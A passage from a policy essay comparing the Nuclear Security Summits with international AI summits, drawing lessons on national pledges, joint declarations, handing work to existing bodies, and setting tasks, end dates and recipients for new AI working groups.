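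Russia, which had the largest stock of weapons-usable nuclear material, announced in late 2014 that it would not attend the last Nuclear Security Summit, and the summit went ahead without it in 2016. Relations with the West had collapsed after Russia seized Crimea, but Russia also objected that a limited group of states was preparing instructions for organisations with a much wider membership.

Obama had never meant the Nuclear Security Summits to be permanent. In 2016 the leaders adopted five action plans, one each for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two existing partnerships against nuclear terrorism and proliferation. The plans set out what the participating countries would support inside those bodies, but did not bind the bodies. About 40 governments also formed a contact group of senior officials to meet every year and follow up on the pledges.

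The handover kept the work going, but officials lost the summit deadlines that had made ministries finish things. The IAEA continued its reviews and held ministerial conferences, yet the Nuclear Threat Initiative found in 2020 that improvement had slowed sharply, and in 2023 that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries. Wars and worsening relations between the nuclear powers explain part of this, so it is unclear how much a fifth or sixth summit would have helped.

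### What AI summits can copy

The national pledge is the easiest element to borrow because a country would not have to negotiate it with 80 other governments. A country with no frontier developer could promise to open a whistleblower channel or name an office for incident reports before the Swiss summit in June 2027, and then report at the summit on whether it had done so.

Gift baskets would also suit AI summits, and the Paris declaration of November 2026 already resembles one. The 35 countries in The Hague asked an existing organisation to circulate their text and left it open to new signatories, which made it easier for China and India to join later without appearing to accept a rival's initiative. The Paris signatories could do the same through the OECD or the UN. According to Government.nl, they have already recognised that the network of institutes can help make evaluation results comparable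 across regions. Using the network for this is a sensible alternative to setting up another body.

Measurement is much harder for AI than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, ship it away and confirm that the reactor no longer has any. No one can measure a model's danger as directly, and a test result may be out of date after the next release. Removing uranium was also usually final, whereas a developer can copy a model or train a new one.

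The incentives differ too. Ukraine's uranium had little commercial value, and the United States helped pay for its removal and for new research equipment. A frontier model may be worth billions of dollars to its developer, and governments see it as a source of military and economic strength. Nearly every state wanted to keep nuclear bombs from terrorists, whereas each of the main AI powers fears that its own restraint would help its rivals.

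The nuclear security summits and the AI summits differ most in the body available to take over their work. By the first nuclear security summit, the IAEA had existed for more than 50 years and had staff, standards and experienced inspectors. The network of AI institutes has a coordinator and a first guidance document. If leaders ended the AI summits now and passed action plans to existing bodies, most of the work on frontier risk would go to institutions that are too small for it or lack the United States or China as a member. Leaders could reasonably plan for such a handover, but they would have to fund it first.

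### What to ask of a new working group

Before leaders announce another group, they should be able to name a task for it that no existing body has. Agreeing on which office in each country receives incident reports, and when it must pass them on, would qualify. "Promoting safe and inclusive AI" would not, because at least five bodies already do it, and neither would writing an incident form, since the OECD has one.

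The group also needs an end date. The Financial Action Task Force lasted for decades under fixed terms, but ministers had to decide each time that its work was worth continuing. Without an end date, whoever wants to close a group has to make the case for closing it, and few governments will risk goodwill to do that.

Finally, a working group's founders should name who will receive its work and what the recipient will do with it. The nuclear action plans met this standard because each went to a particular organisation already working on the subject. A report addressed to "the international community" can be published without any ministry having to respond to it.

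A mandate that met all three conditions might read, "By 1 June 2027, officials from the participating governments will agree on one contact point for each country and a common deadline for passing on reports of serious incidents. They will deliver the list to the OECD, which will publish it, and the group will then close." The job is small enough to finish before the Swiss summit, and any failure would be obvious.

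By these standards, the network of institutes does fairly well. It has a distinct task, making test methods comparable, and outside evaluators can use its guidance, though it has no end date. WAICO has a permanent headquarters and aims that overlap with the UN's, so its members will have to show what it can do that the UN's 27 centres cannot. Guterres asked governments to develop his framework within a year but left open which existing tasks it would replace. Unless member states settle that at the start, they could spend much of the year arguing over work the institutes and the OECD have already begun.
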